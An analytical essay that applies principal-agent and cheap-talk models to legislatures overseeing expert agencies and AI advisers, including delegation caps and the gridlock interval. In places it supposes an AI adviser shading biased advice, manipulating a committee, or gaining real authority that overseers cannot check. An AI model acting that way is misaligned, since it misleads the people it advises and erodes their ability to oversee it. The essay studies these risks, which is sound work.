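# Legislatures and expert agencies as a model for overseeing AI advisers

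## Why legislatures delegate to people who know more than they do

Legislatures make laws on subjects that few of their members understand in technical detail, and they leave much of that detail to specialist agencies. Political scientists study this as a problem of delegation, in which one party hands a task to another that knows more, then tries to keep some control over the result. Governments now face a new form of the problem because they have recently begun to take analysis and recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose work few officials can check.

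Air pollution law in the United States is a clear example of the older form of delegation. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit fine particles in the air at a level that protects public health, but leaves the number to the agency. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. Caputo (2026) reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that this change took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanatory preamble. To judge whether the limit should be 9 rather than 8 or 10, a member of Congress would have to weigh epidemiological studies and exposure models, and very few could. Judges are hardly better placed. During the Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

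Now suppose that a congressional committee gives the same studies and comments to an AI adviser, an AI system that informs or recommends public decisions while humans keep the formal power to make them. The system recommends 9. The committee may have saved years of work, but its members still cannot tell whether 9 is right. They also have new worries, such as who trained the system and whether its answer is based on all 700,000 comments or a small sample. Legislatures have long experience of controlling expert officials, but it is an open question how much of it would help this committee. The answer depends on why each method of control works on officials.

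### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

In economics, a principal delegates a task or asks for advice, and an agent acts or advises on the principal's behalf. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, pointed out that this relation becomes a problem only when there is uncertainty and the two parties have unequal information. The agent knows things relevant to the decision that the principal does not. This information asymmetry is also the reason for delegating, because a legislature that knew everything its agency knew would need the agency only for its labour. *From classical to progressive liberalism*, by Foster and Warren, summarises the classic model, in which a politician grants a bureaucrat discretion, meaning a range of choices, because the bureaucrat knows what policies will do and the politician does not.

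Arrow distinguished hidden action from hidden information. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. A patient cannot tell how diligent a physician has been, even from the outcome, because recovery depends only partly on the physician's care. With hidden information, the principal may see what the agent does but not know whether it was right given what the agent knew. Arrow's example is a planned economy, where factory managers know what their plants can produce and the central planners do not. The managers have reason to understate capacity because a low target is easier to meet.

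Both occur in the air pollution case. Anyone can read the new limit, but only the EPA's staff know how strong they really thought the evidence was (hidden information) and how carefully they went through it (hidden action). Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, note that courts can see whether an agency followed its procedures, compiled a record and answered objections. Courts are much worse at judging the science, and they never see a good deal of the analysis because it happens informally. In their model, an overseer who can only approve or veto a rule does get better rules, but the agency puts too much work into what the overseer can observe and too little into the rest, which is consistent with a rule having a 200-page preamble.

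A principal loses something to hidden information even when it designs the incentives well. Arrow gives the example of a monopoly utility that serves heavy and light users and cannot tell them apart. If the utility offers each group a package priced at its full value to that group, the heavy users buy the light users' package. To prevent this, the utility has to charge heavy users less than they would be willing to pay, and it earns most by also making the light users' package inefficiently small. Similarly, a legislature can either leave the agency some advantage from what it knows or impose a rule that fits the facts badly. Political scientists use the term "agency loss" for what the principal loses because the agent does not act exactly as a fully informed principal would. Control can reduce this loss, but a principal that insists on eliminating it will usually give up the agent's expertise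 as well.

### Weber on the amateur and the expert

The sociologist Max Weber described the same imbalance in *Economy and Society* (1968 translation), decades before economists had a theory of it. Weber thought a political master dealing with a trained official is always "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary monarch or the people themselves. Officials, Weber wrote, increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and they resist a parliament's attempts to gain its own expertise because an ill-informed parliament is a weak one. Even an absolute ruler like Frederick the Great of Prussia had this problem. He issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

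Weber argued that experts do not gain power merely by being indispensable, since slave economies could not do without their slaves either. The ruler's sources of information mattered more. A constitutional king often had more influence over the administration than an absolute monarch, because he learned from public criticism what his officials would not tell him, while the absolute monarch heard only from the bureaucracy. Rulers also learned to seat several experts on one council and let them check each other. A legislature that relied on a single AI system, and had no other source of information about that system's reliability, would be closer to the absolute monarch's position than to the constitutional king's.

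To govern a new technology, the state has to become more expert, but as it does, the courts, Congress and the public find it harder to follow what it is doing. Caputo calls this dilemma the "capability-accountability trap" and dates its American history from 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission because judges and legislators could not set railway rates quickly or expertly enough.

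### Drift, coalitional drift and slack

An agent can fail its principal in more than one way, and a remedy for one failure may not help with another. One such failure is bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves policy away from what the enacting legislature intended. For example, drift occurs if the Congress that passed the Clean Air Act would have chosen a limit of 9 had its members understood all the evidence, but the agency chooses 12 because its senior staff sympathise with the power companies. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson list several causes of drift, including capture by regulated firms, officials' hopes for their later careers, and cognitive bias. Officials can therefore cause drift without being disloyal, if they sincerely misjudge the evidence in a consistent direction.

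Coalitional drift happens when the legislature changes. The members who passed the law retire or lose their seats, and their successors rewrite it or press the agency to apply it differently. In the example, the agency would have held to 9, but a new majority pushes it to 12. Protecting a law against one kind of drift tends to expose it to the other. An agency that later politicians cannot influence can keep to the original bargain, but it is also hard to correct if it departs from that bargain.

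Slack is insufficient effort, as when the agency reads only half the studies and perhaps arrives at 9 by luck. Some writers count slack as a form of drift, and others call it shirking. Separating slack from drift matters in practice because closer inspection of working hours will not change an official's policy views.

The two failures may trade off against each other. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), describes a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which officials are either "slackers", who care little about policy, or "zealots", who care a great deal. The private sector pays better, so government can attract expertise only by offering discretion, which only zealots value enough to spend years learning a subject. A legislature can therefore have clerks with little expertise or experts with strong opinions, but not neutral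 experts. If the model is right, a legislature that wants experts has to accept some drift. AI advisers have an advantage over officials here, because they don't need to be promised discretion before they will acquire knowledge. One of the standard arguments for granting discretion therefore does not apply to them.

### Control before and after the fact

Legislatures respond with two kinds of control. Ex ante controls are constraints set before the agency acts. A statute can narrow the agency's discretion, require procedures such as publishing a draft and answering comments, or give the agency a single measurable goal, as many countries do with their central banks. Ex post controls are responses after the agency has acted, such as a hearing, a budget cut, or a new law. To use them, the legislature has to find out what happened, either by inspecting the agency's work or by relying on affected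 people to complain.

Some tools belong to both families. A sunset clause, which ends a programme or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it, goes into the law in advance but takes effect years later. Budgets also come up every year, though the economist William Niskanen modelled agencies as using their private knowledge of costs to get more money than they need. A legislature can also hire its own experts, which makes every other tool work better because someone on its side can then understand the agency's analysis.

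Scholars disagree about the balance between procedures set in advance and later punishment. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, argued that legislatures need such procedures because punishment often cannot restore the original bargain.

### The comparison, term by term

Applying this to an AI adviser requires saying what fills each role. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue that six standard assumptions of principal-agent theory all apply to AI in public administration, though some only after adjustment. The table compares the two cases for a legislature.

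| | Legislature and agency | Legislature and AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The coalition that passed the law, then its successors | The members or committee that ask for advice |
| Agent | The agency and its officials | The AI system, with a developer behind it |
| What the agent knows | Technical facts, costs, how the programme runs in practice | Wide technical knowledge, plus any records that users supply |
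| What stays hidden | Officials' effort and private judgement | How the system arrived at its answer |
| What the agent may want | Policy goals, promotion, a larger budget, an easier life | Whatever its training and instructions make it favour |
| Who can punish it | Legislature, president, courts | Users can drop it, the developer can retrain it, and fines fall on the firm |

The first row is a simplification. A legislature is already a principal with many members, and an AI adviser has further principals, since its developer shaped its behaviour before any committee used it and the office that bought it may have added instructions. Principal-agent theory usually assumes that the principal can dictate terms. Wuttke and colleagues doubt that governments can do so when they depend on outside vendors and standard products, and they add that taking a task back is difficult once a system has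 replaced human experts. They also treat the public as the ultimate principal. In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, describing the efficiency gains from AI in government raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control.

The comparison with agencies assumes little about what it means for an AI adviser to "want" something. In formal models of advice, the agent's bias, written *b*, is only the distance between the outcome the agent wants and the one the principal wants. Wuttke and colleagues hold that AI systems have no intentions and attribute the divergence to skewed training data, errors in the model's specification and badly defined objectives. Others would dispute the claim about intentions, but in either case the committee receives advice that leans in some direction and has to find out which.

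Punishment carries over less well to AI advisers. An official can lose a promotion or a job, and the threat works because the official cares. In the United States, the rules on who may carry out that threat changed on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can no longer shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. With an AI system, the sanction usually falls on the supplier. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to drop the AI company Anthropic after it refused to let its AI be used in surveillance and autonomous weapons. The order penalized the company for its policy, not for the quality of any advice. Arrow, writing about physicians, observed that professional ethics and reputation do much of what contracts cannot. It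 is unclear what would do the same for an AI adviser, and this is one of several objections to the comparison.

### Advising and deciding

An EPA limit binds polluters unless a court or a new law overturns it, while an AI adviser only recommends. The adviser's power may not be much smaller, however. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A committee that cannot evaluate a recommendation and has no better source will tend to adopt it, so the adviser holds much of the real authority even though the committee keeps the formal authority.

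American rules on government AI already depend on this difference. In 2024 agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes affecting rights or safety. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the current rule covers only "high-impact" systems that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that were no longer flagged, including machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. Under such a rule, a system can influence every case an office handles and still not be covered, as long as a human signs off at the end.

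### How governments use AI in 2026

The best public evidence on American practice is an inventory that the White House Office of Management and Budget published in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive counts 56 reporting agencies and a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings counts 41 agencies and a rise of 69%, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,130. The two agree on the 2025 total but not the 2024 total, so the increase is best described as "roughly doubled". Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the uses had reached a pilot or full deployment.

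Much of this is routine office work. The common categories are summarising text, finding patterns in data, predictive modelling and chatbots. But a summary is a kind of advice when the reader will never open the original, and some uses are more serious. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists a tool that summarises clinical data among its high-impact systems, and 170 of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement. The inventory is also incomplete, because agencies report on themselves, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and congressional offices are not included. It measures how widely agencies use AI but provides little information about how much anyone relies on the output.

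Caputo calls AI "likely the most powerful cognitive technology ever built" and argues that current systems can already search, summarise and classify the kind of record that an agency compiles for a major rule. Brookings warns that AI is changing so fast that a pilot project may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. A legislature needs to watch the capability gap, which is how far an agent's ability exceeds that of whoever oversees it. An adviser that outperforms the committee and its staff can make that gap wide, even if it does not outperform the EPA's best scientists.

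The overseers are not catching up quickly in expertise. Brookings found that fewer than 3% of the federal government's technical job listings since 2016 have mentioned AI skills. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the origin. The government's inventory lists 445 uses as high-impact, and the budget office requires information about testing, monitoring and appeals for each. Some of that information is missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation.

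## When to follow, limit or ignore a better-informed adviser

A committee that receives a recommendation it cannot check can ignore the adviser and rely on what it already knows, listen and then decide for itself, let the adviser decide, or let the adviser decide within limits. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents a model of advice that economists have since used to calculate exactly how much the committee loses under each option.

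In the most common version, the committee chooses a number, and its best choice depends on a fact, "the state", that only the adviser knows. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The committee's loss is the square of the distance between its choice and the state, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser's loss has the same form, except that its ideal number is always higher than the committee's by the bias, *b*, which both sides know. Giving advice, true or false, does not itself add to the adviser's loss, which is why game theorists call this "cheap talk".

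In the earlier example of the limit on fine particles, suppose the committee thinks the right annual limit could be anything from 5 to 15 micrograms per cubic metre, with every value equally likely. State 0 stands for 5 micrograms and state 1 for 15. A bias of 0.1 means that the adviser always prefers a limit 1 microgram laxer than the one the committee would choose if it understood all the evidence.

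### Why biased advice becomes coarse

If the committee took the adviser's numbers at face value, an adviser that knew the right limit was 9 would report 10. The committee knows the bias, so it would learn to subtract 1. The adviser would then report 11, and so on until the numbers were uninformative. Exact reporting fails even though the bias is small and both sides know its size.

The committee can still trust vaguer reports. Suppose the adviser reports only "strict" or "lax". The committee takes "strict" to mean that the right limit is between 5 and 8, and sets it in the middle, at 6.5. It takes "lax" to mean between 8 and 15, and sets 11.5. An adviser that knows the right limit is 7 would like 8, but it can't exaggerate slightly to get it. It can get only 6.5 or 11.5, and 6.5 is closer to 8, so it honestly reports "strict". The dividing line has to be at 8 because an adviser that knows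 the right limit is exactly 8 wants 9, which is equally far from 6.5 and 11.5.

In the MIT lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general pattern from this indifference at the dividing line. Each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. In the example, the intervals are 3 and 7 micrograms long, a difference of four times the bias. If the shortest interval has length *x*, then *N* intervals cover *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must fit into a range of length 1. The adviser can therefore convey *N* distinguishable messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. With *b* = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the adviser can convey two. Cutting the bias to 0.01 raises the number to only seven, and at a bias of 0.25 or more the adviser can convey nothing.

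Crawford and Sobel proved that all equilibria take this form under fairly general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected errors in part of the proof, and the theorem still holds.

Each recommendation covers a range of evidence, and the ranges widen in the direction of the adviser's bias. An adviser that leans towards lax limits can be fairly precise when it recommends a strict one, but its lax recommendations cover a much wider range. A committee that knows the direction of the adviser's bias should therefore learn more from advice that goes against it.

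With *N* messages, the committee's expected loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The first term is the loss if all the intervals were equally long, since the committee still wouldn't know where in an interval the state lies. The second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. Coarse messages also hurt the adviser, whose expected loss is the committee's plus *b*². A biased adviser would therefore do better on average by binding itself to tell the truth, but a human expert can rarely make such a promise credible. A developer might train an AI adviser to report evidence accurately whatever its other leanings, but unless the committee could verify this, it would have no more reason to believe the promise than a human expert's.

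The formula also assumes that the committee and the adviser have settled on the most informative equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which the committee ignores everything it hears, so the adviser has no reason to report anything meaningful. A committee could get stuck in that equilibrium even with an adviser whose advice would have been useful.

### Ignoring, delegating and setting a cap

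A committee that ignores the adviser does best to choose 0.5, the middle of the range, and its expected loss is 1/12. If it delegates fully, the adviser always chooses its own ideal, so the committee's error is always *b* and its loss is *b*². The committee gives up control, but the decision uses all of the adviser's information.

The committee can do better still by letting the adviser choose any number up to a cap of 1 − *b*. The economist Bengt Holmström first studied delegation as the choice of a set of permitted decisions, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano identified the capped rule as the best one that involves no randomness. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that adding randomness would not improve on it. The adviser chooses the cap whenever the state is above 1 − 2*b*. The cap is set at 1 − *b* because that is the average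 of those states, and so the number the committee would choose if it knew only that the state was in that range. When the state is lower, the adviser uses everything it knows, and its choice misses the committee's ideal by *b*. The expected loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3 for any bias up to 1/2. For larger biases, the best rule fixes the choice at 0.5 and leaves the adviser no discretion.

| Committee's choice | Expected loss | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
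|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the adviser | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Hear advice, then decide | 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Delegate fully | *b*² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegate with a cap at 1 − *b* | *b*² − 4*b*³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

With the smaller bias, full delegation produces a third of the expected loss that the committee would face if it heard advice and then decided. In the particle example, the typical error (the square root of the expected loss) is 2.9 micrograms if the committee ignores the adviser, 1.8 if it takes advice and 1.0 if it delegates. Delegating with a cap of 14 micrograms is only slightly better than full delegation. With the larger bias, advice is worthless because the adviser cannot credibly send even two distinct messages, and full delegation is a little worse than ignoring the adviser. The committee can still benefit from the adviser's knowledge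 by delegating with a cap of 12 micrograms, which cuts the expected loss by about a third compared with ignoring the adviser.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) concludes that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than consult it, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the version above, the second term in the loss from advice is at least *b*² when there are two or more messages, so delegation is better whenever advice conveys any information. The paper also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. These results are awkward for the standard arrangement with AI advisers, in which humans keep the final say. In these models, keeping the final say makes the advice less informative, because the adviser shades its message to influence whoever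 will make the decision.

Better conversation recovers little of the difference. Goltsman and colleagues calculated the smallest loss the committee could achieve while keeping its freedom to decide, even with a neutral mediator passing messages between the two sides. That loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.030 for the smaller bias and 0.070 for the larger. The ideal mediator blurs the adviser's report and adds noise. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reaches the same figure with a faulty channel that sometimes replaces the adviser's message with a random one. Noise helps because it loosens the link between the adviser's report and the committee's decision, which makes the adviser willing to reveal more. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds of ordinary conversation do as well as the mediator. A committee facing a bias of 0.1 could therefore cut its loss from 0.031 to 0.030 by talking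 longer, while delegation would cut it to 0.010. Real committees also ask questions to catch mistakes and compare the answers with other sources, and the model leaves out both.

Delegation produces these gains only if the committee keeps its promise. When the adviser picks 10, the committee can work out that the right limit is 9 and will be tempted to set 9 instead. An adviser that expects this will stop revealing all it knows and go back to giving only coarse advice. A statute that gives an agency the power to decide makes the promise more credible, because a legislature cannot amend statutes quickly. An AI adviser usually has no such statute behind it. Unless the committee binds itself in some other way, it is in the position described in the table's second row.

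Crawford and Sobel's adviser already knows the state of the world, but real experts choose what to investigate, and Deimen and Szalay (2017) argue that this choice can depend on who makes the decision. An expert with the power to decide will learn whatever helps it reach its own preferred outcome. An expert that has to persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount such information, and in some problems it responds by learning things that are equally useful to both. In those cases, the listener does better to take the expert's advice into account and make the decision than to delegate it. An AI adviser also chooses what to learn when it selects which studies to retrieve and which of 700,000 comments to read, so letting it decide the outcome as well could make its research more one-sided.

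### Delegating to allies

The best cap falls as the bias rises, from no restriction at *b* = 0 to no discretion at *b* = 1/2. Political scientists call this the ally principle, meaning that a principal should delegate more to agents who share its aims. In Gailmard and Patty's model of slackers and zealots, as Magazinnik summarises it, a principal supports the development of expertise only when the agent's preferences are close enough to its own.

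American legislation broadly fits the principle. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran coded more than 250 major federal laws from the decades after the Second World War. For each law, they measured the share of provisions that gave authority to the executive, then lowered that figure to account for constraints such as time limits and reporting duties. They found that Congress granted less discretion when the president came from the other party.

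In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used the length of laws to measure how much discretion they leave officials, reasoning that more words on the same subject usually leave less for officials to settle. They compared American states' laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and labour laws across parliamentary democracies. State laws were longer when the legislature and the governor were in conflict, but chiefly where legislators had the pay and resources to write longer laws. A legislature that distrusts the executive may therefore still leave it wide discretion because it lacks the capacity to write detailed laws. AI drafting tools could provide some of that capacity, but the legislature would then depend on an AI adviser to write the limits on its agencies.

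Both studies rely on proxies. A long law can grant sweeping powers in great detail, and a count of provisions treats a trivial power like a major one. The evidence is also correlational, since divided government is not randomly assigned. Still, two quite different measures support the same conclusion, which makes it more likely that legislators consider who will receive the power they delegate.

A cap also works only if the agent obeys it. *A Political-Economic Model of Police Administration* (Clark, 2024) models a police chief who limits the tactics officers may use. An officer may break the limit because of personal bias, because he is protected from discipline, or because a rare and extreme event seems to demand it. The chief therefore has to consider how officers will respond to a limit as well as which tactics are desirable, and a strict limit can have unintended effects. A legislature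 that capped what officials may approve on an AI adviser's recommendation would face the same problem with those officials.

Legislators can apply the ally principle to an agency because they can infer its leanings from the president's party, who runs the agency and where its senior staff used to work. They have few such cues about an AI adviser. Its developer's public positions may be a poor guide to how it weighs asthma cases against electricity prices. To find out, a committee would have to test the adviser on questions where the committee already had a view.

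### What a wider knowledge gap changes

An AI adviser might know far more than any agency does, and the model can represent this by increasing the width of the range of states from 1 to *L*. A larger *L* means the committee is more uncertain about something the adviser knows. Dividing every distance by *L* gives the original problem with a bias of *b*/*L*, and multiplying the resulting losses by *L*² gives the losses for the wider range. The committee's loss from ignoring the adviser is now *L*²/12, while its loss from full delegation is still *b*².

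With a bias of 0.3, full delegation was the worst option in the table. If the range doubles to 2, the loss is 0.333 from ignoring the adviser and 0.173 from relying on advice, but still 0.090 from full delegation. If the range grows to 10, those losses are 8.33, 0.97 and 0.090, and a cap at *L* − *b* reduces the loss from delegation only to 0.086. The loss from relying on advice alone grows roughly in proportion to the knowledge gap, at about *bL*/3. On this reasoning, a legislature whose adviser knows vastly more than it does should mostly let the adviser decide.

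That conclusion holds only if the bias stays fixed as the gap widens. If the bias grows in proportion to *L*, the ranking of the options never changes, and full delegation beats ignoring the adviser only while the bias is below about 29% of the range. An AI adviser's bias may not stay fixed, because developers correct a system's bias largely by judging its answers, and people are worst at judging answers to questions the system knows much more about than they do.

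The conclusion also requires the committee to know the bias. When it does not, the expected loss from full delegation is the average of *b*², which equals the square of the average bias plus its variance. An adviser that is equally likely to lean 0.3 upwards or 0.3 downwards has an average bias of zero, yet the expected loss from delegating to it is 0.090, more than the loss from ignoring it when the range is 1. A cap guards against only one of the two leanings. Not knowing the bias also impairs advice. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, note a result by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken that communication remains inefficient if there is any chance that the adviser's interests differ from the committee's. The committee's doubts would therefore make communication inefficient even with an AI adviser that was perfectly loyal.

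### Accuracy, misalignment and reach

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that assuming a known bias is unrealistic for AI systems. They ask when a principal should delegate to a system if the principal is uncertain about the system's accuracy, values and reach (the set of actions available to it).

Delegating every possible decision, rather than only decisions of a particular kind, is rational only under severe conditions. If the principal and the agent have the same values, the principal must totally trust the agent's beliefs. This means that, for any quantity and any amount, if the principal learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least that amount, the principal must expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the principal must agree with the agent's preference between any two options once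 it knows what the agent believes and wants. It is hard to think of an adviser, human or artificial, that a legislature could regard in either of these ways.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and a 40% chance whenever it is not. The forecaster is badly underconfident, but its forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. A principal that can only put the chance of rain at 50% should let the forecaster decide whether to accept bets on rain, whatever the price, even though it would overrule some of the forecaster's choices if it saw the forecasts. For instance, after forecasting 60%, the forecaster would refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, whereas a principal that saw the forecast would know that rain was certain and take the bet.

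Better information does not always outweigh different values, however. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice must decide whether to open it and take the contents. Her expected gain from opening it is 2, so she would open it if she decided alone. Bob knows one of the two values that the box does not contain, but he values the contents either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she doesn't know which. Across the twelve equally likely cases, Alice would gain an average of about 1.92 if Bob decided. This is slightly less than 2, so she should keep the decision, but she should let Bob decide if he were slightly better informed.

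Crawford and Sobel's model does not include reach, because both sides choose from the same numbers. Herrmann and colleagues give Alice three boxes with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can open the same three and two more, which average 2.5 and 5. He has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but she does better by delegating to him because he has better options. An AI adviser might likewise find policy options that a committee's staff would never have considered. Reach can also do harm, and Herrmann and colleagues mention manipulation techniques that humans lack and high-stakes automated negotiations. An adviser that could change what the committee wants would break an assumption that all of these models share.

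The paper assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and maximise expected utility, which its authors concede is rarely true, particularly of neural networks. They reasonably regard their result on delegating everything as a lower bound, since the difficulty should only grow when the agent is opaque. But their more permissive conclusion, that a flawed but capable agent can deserve a limited task, is harder to use, because a legislature would need estimates of the agent's accuracy, values and reach for each kind of question. It might have these for tax revenue forecasts, which it can compare with the outcome a year later, but it is much less likely to have them for a new particle limit, whose effects on health may take decades to appear.

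### Real authority without formal power

Aghion and Tirole explain why a legislature often cannot choose how much power an AI adviser gets. In their model, a principal (here, the legislature) and an agent (the adviser) each try to find out which of several projects is worthwhile, each with its own probability of success. At least one project would be a disaster, so a principal that has learned nothing will not pick one at random. It approves whatever the agent proposes if their interests overlap enough.

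Suppose a committee understands one issue in ten for itself and its adviser has an answer nine times in ten. Although the committee keeps the formal right to decide every issue, it makes its own choice in 10% of cases, the adviser's preferred option prevails in 81%, and nothing happens in the remaining 9%.

The principal also chooses how hard to study, and a good adviser gives it less reason to study hard. Suppose the adviser's favourite option gives the committee 80% of the benefit it would get from its own favourite. Learning the facts independently is then worth 60% of the full benefit to the committee if the adviser finds an answer half the time, but only 20% if the adviser always finds one. A rational committee will therefore study less as the adviser improves, and the adviser's real authority will grow both because its answers are better and because the committee studies less.

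Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and legislatures meet most of them. Overloaded principals have little time for each decision, and urgent decisions leave no time for a thorough investigation. Authority also shifts to the subordinate when there are many principals, because each one gets only a fraction of the benefit of checking. A member of a large legislature who spends a month examining an AI adviser's analysis does all the work but shares the benefit with hundreds of colleagues.

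Losing this control has a benefit when the agent is human. An official who expects to have a say works harder to find good projects, and a principal that checks everything discourages that effort. An AI adviser doesn't need this incentive, so a committee can check it as closely as the committee's time and knowledge allow.

### Expertise that one recommendation does not reveal

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a committee that learned the adviser's true ideal policy could find its own by subtracting the bias, *b*. Callander objected in *A Theory of Policy Expertise* (2008) that real expertise does not work like this. In the older models, an expert knows a single piece of information, so one recommendation can make a layperson an expert too. Callander calls such expertise invertible. A clean air bill may combine a limit with a monitoring network, deadlines and exemptions. A committee might be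 sure that an adviser's draft favours the power companies and still not know which clause to change, or what else would go wrong if it did.

Callander represents this with a path that drifts in a known direction but wanders randomly. Each point on the path is a policy, and its height is the outcome, measured as the distance from what the committee wants. The expert knows the whole path, but the committee knows only where the status quo lies and how the path tends to behave. When the expert recommends a policy, the committee learns something about similar policies and very little about distant ones.

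Suppose that the recommended policy gives the expert its ideal outcome, which differs from the committee's by a bias of *b*. The committee could move further along the path, with each step bringing the outcome *m* closer to its own ideal on average and adding *v* to the variance. With squared losses, a small step reduces the committee's expected loss by about 2*bm* through the better average outcome but raises it by *v* through the added variance. The committee should accept the recommendation unchanged if *b* is no more than *v*/(2*m*). If *m* is 1 and *v* is 0.8, it should follow an expert with a bias of up to 0.4, even though it knows that the recommendation serves the expert.

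Aybas and Callander extend the result to larger biases. When the range of possible policies is limited, the expert sometimes cannot reach its own ideal, and its best available policy is then also the committee's best. The committee cannot tell when this is so, but the possibility makes departing from the recommendation less attractive. If the range is narrow enough, the committee follows the expert for any bias that still leaves the committee better off than under the status quo, and the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full power to decide. Deimen and Szalay, in a separate model where the informed side gathers its own evidence, also describe a case in which that side gets its way whoever holds formal authority.

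These results make the commitment problem less severe. A legislature has no reason to break its promise to follow an expert if it cannot use the recommendation to find a better policy, and Callander predicts that legislatures can delegate only issues that are complex enough. But if the two want different outcomes, the expert takes the gains. Aybas and Callander distinguish influence, which is how closely the decision follows the expert's information, from power, which is how far the outcome favours the expert. The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model has some influence but no power, while an adviser on a complex matter can have both.

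A committee that adopts an AI adviser's draft without amendment may therefore be acting rationally, even if the draft is biased against its interests. Unlike Callander's legislature, the committee can, with little effort, ask an AI system for twenty alternative drafts and an estimate of what each would do, which would show more of how outcomes vary with policy. But if the same system writes the estimates, they could share the first draft's bias, and the committee would need to check at least a few of them independently before it could rely on the rest.

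## Why a legislature often cannot undo what an agency has done

McCubbins and colleagues argue that even a legislature that could watch everything its agency did often could not restore the original bargain after the agency departed from it. A new law needs the consent of several parties, and once the agency has acted, its policy is the new status quo. Each party compares a correction with that policy, and one that supported the original bargain may prefer the agency's version and refuse consent.

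### A pollution limit that nobody can change back

Suppose the House of Representatives, the Senate and the President are bargaining over a pollution limit on a scale that starts at 0, where higher numbers are laxer. The House wants 2, the Senate 6 and the President 9. Each prefers limits closer to its own ideal, and a bill needs the consent of all three. They all think the existing limit of 14 is too lax, and they pass a law that sets it at 5.

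The agency then sets the limit at 8. Both chambers would vote to return it to 5, but the President wants 9 and vetoes the bill. No other bill can pass either, because the President accepts only limits between 8 and 10 and both chambers want one below 8.

If the agency implements 12, even the President wants a correction. But the President's ideal is 9, and any policy below 6 is further from 9 than 12 is, so the President would still reject 5.

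| Limit the agency implements | House accepts | Senate accepts | President accepts | Where policy can end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 | 6 to 12 | 6 to 9 |
| 14 | 0 to 14 | 0 to 14 | 4 to 14 | 4 to 9 |

Bargaining determines where policy ends up within the last column's range. After the agency sets the limit at 12, the chambers can get 6 if they convince the President that no second bill will follow a veto. If the President can credibly hold out for a better bill, the result will be closer to 9. A flagrant violation can be easier to repair than a modest one. If the agency ignores the law altogether and leaves the limit at 14, the three are back where they started and can agree on 5 again.

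No coalition can change a limit anywhere from 2 to 9, because the House blocks every increase and the President blocks every decrease. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. An agency that wanted the laxest possible limit would choose 9 rather than 12, because 9 will last, while 12 could prompt a law that might lower it to 6. The agency can do this openly, because its power comes from setting a limit that politicians then can't agree to change.

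The agency can also choose which politician to please. McCubbins and colleagues point out that this gives each politician a reason to spend effort winning it over, which is wasteful for all of them and lets the agency ask for something in return. The President can dismiss agency heads and issue executive orders without a vote in Congress, and so starts with an advantage. A President who disliked policy 5 could sign the law anyway and then press the agency to implement policy 8.

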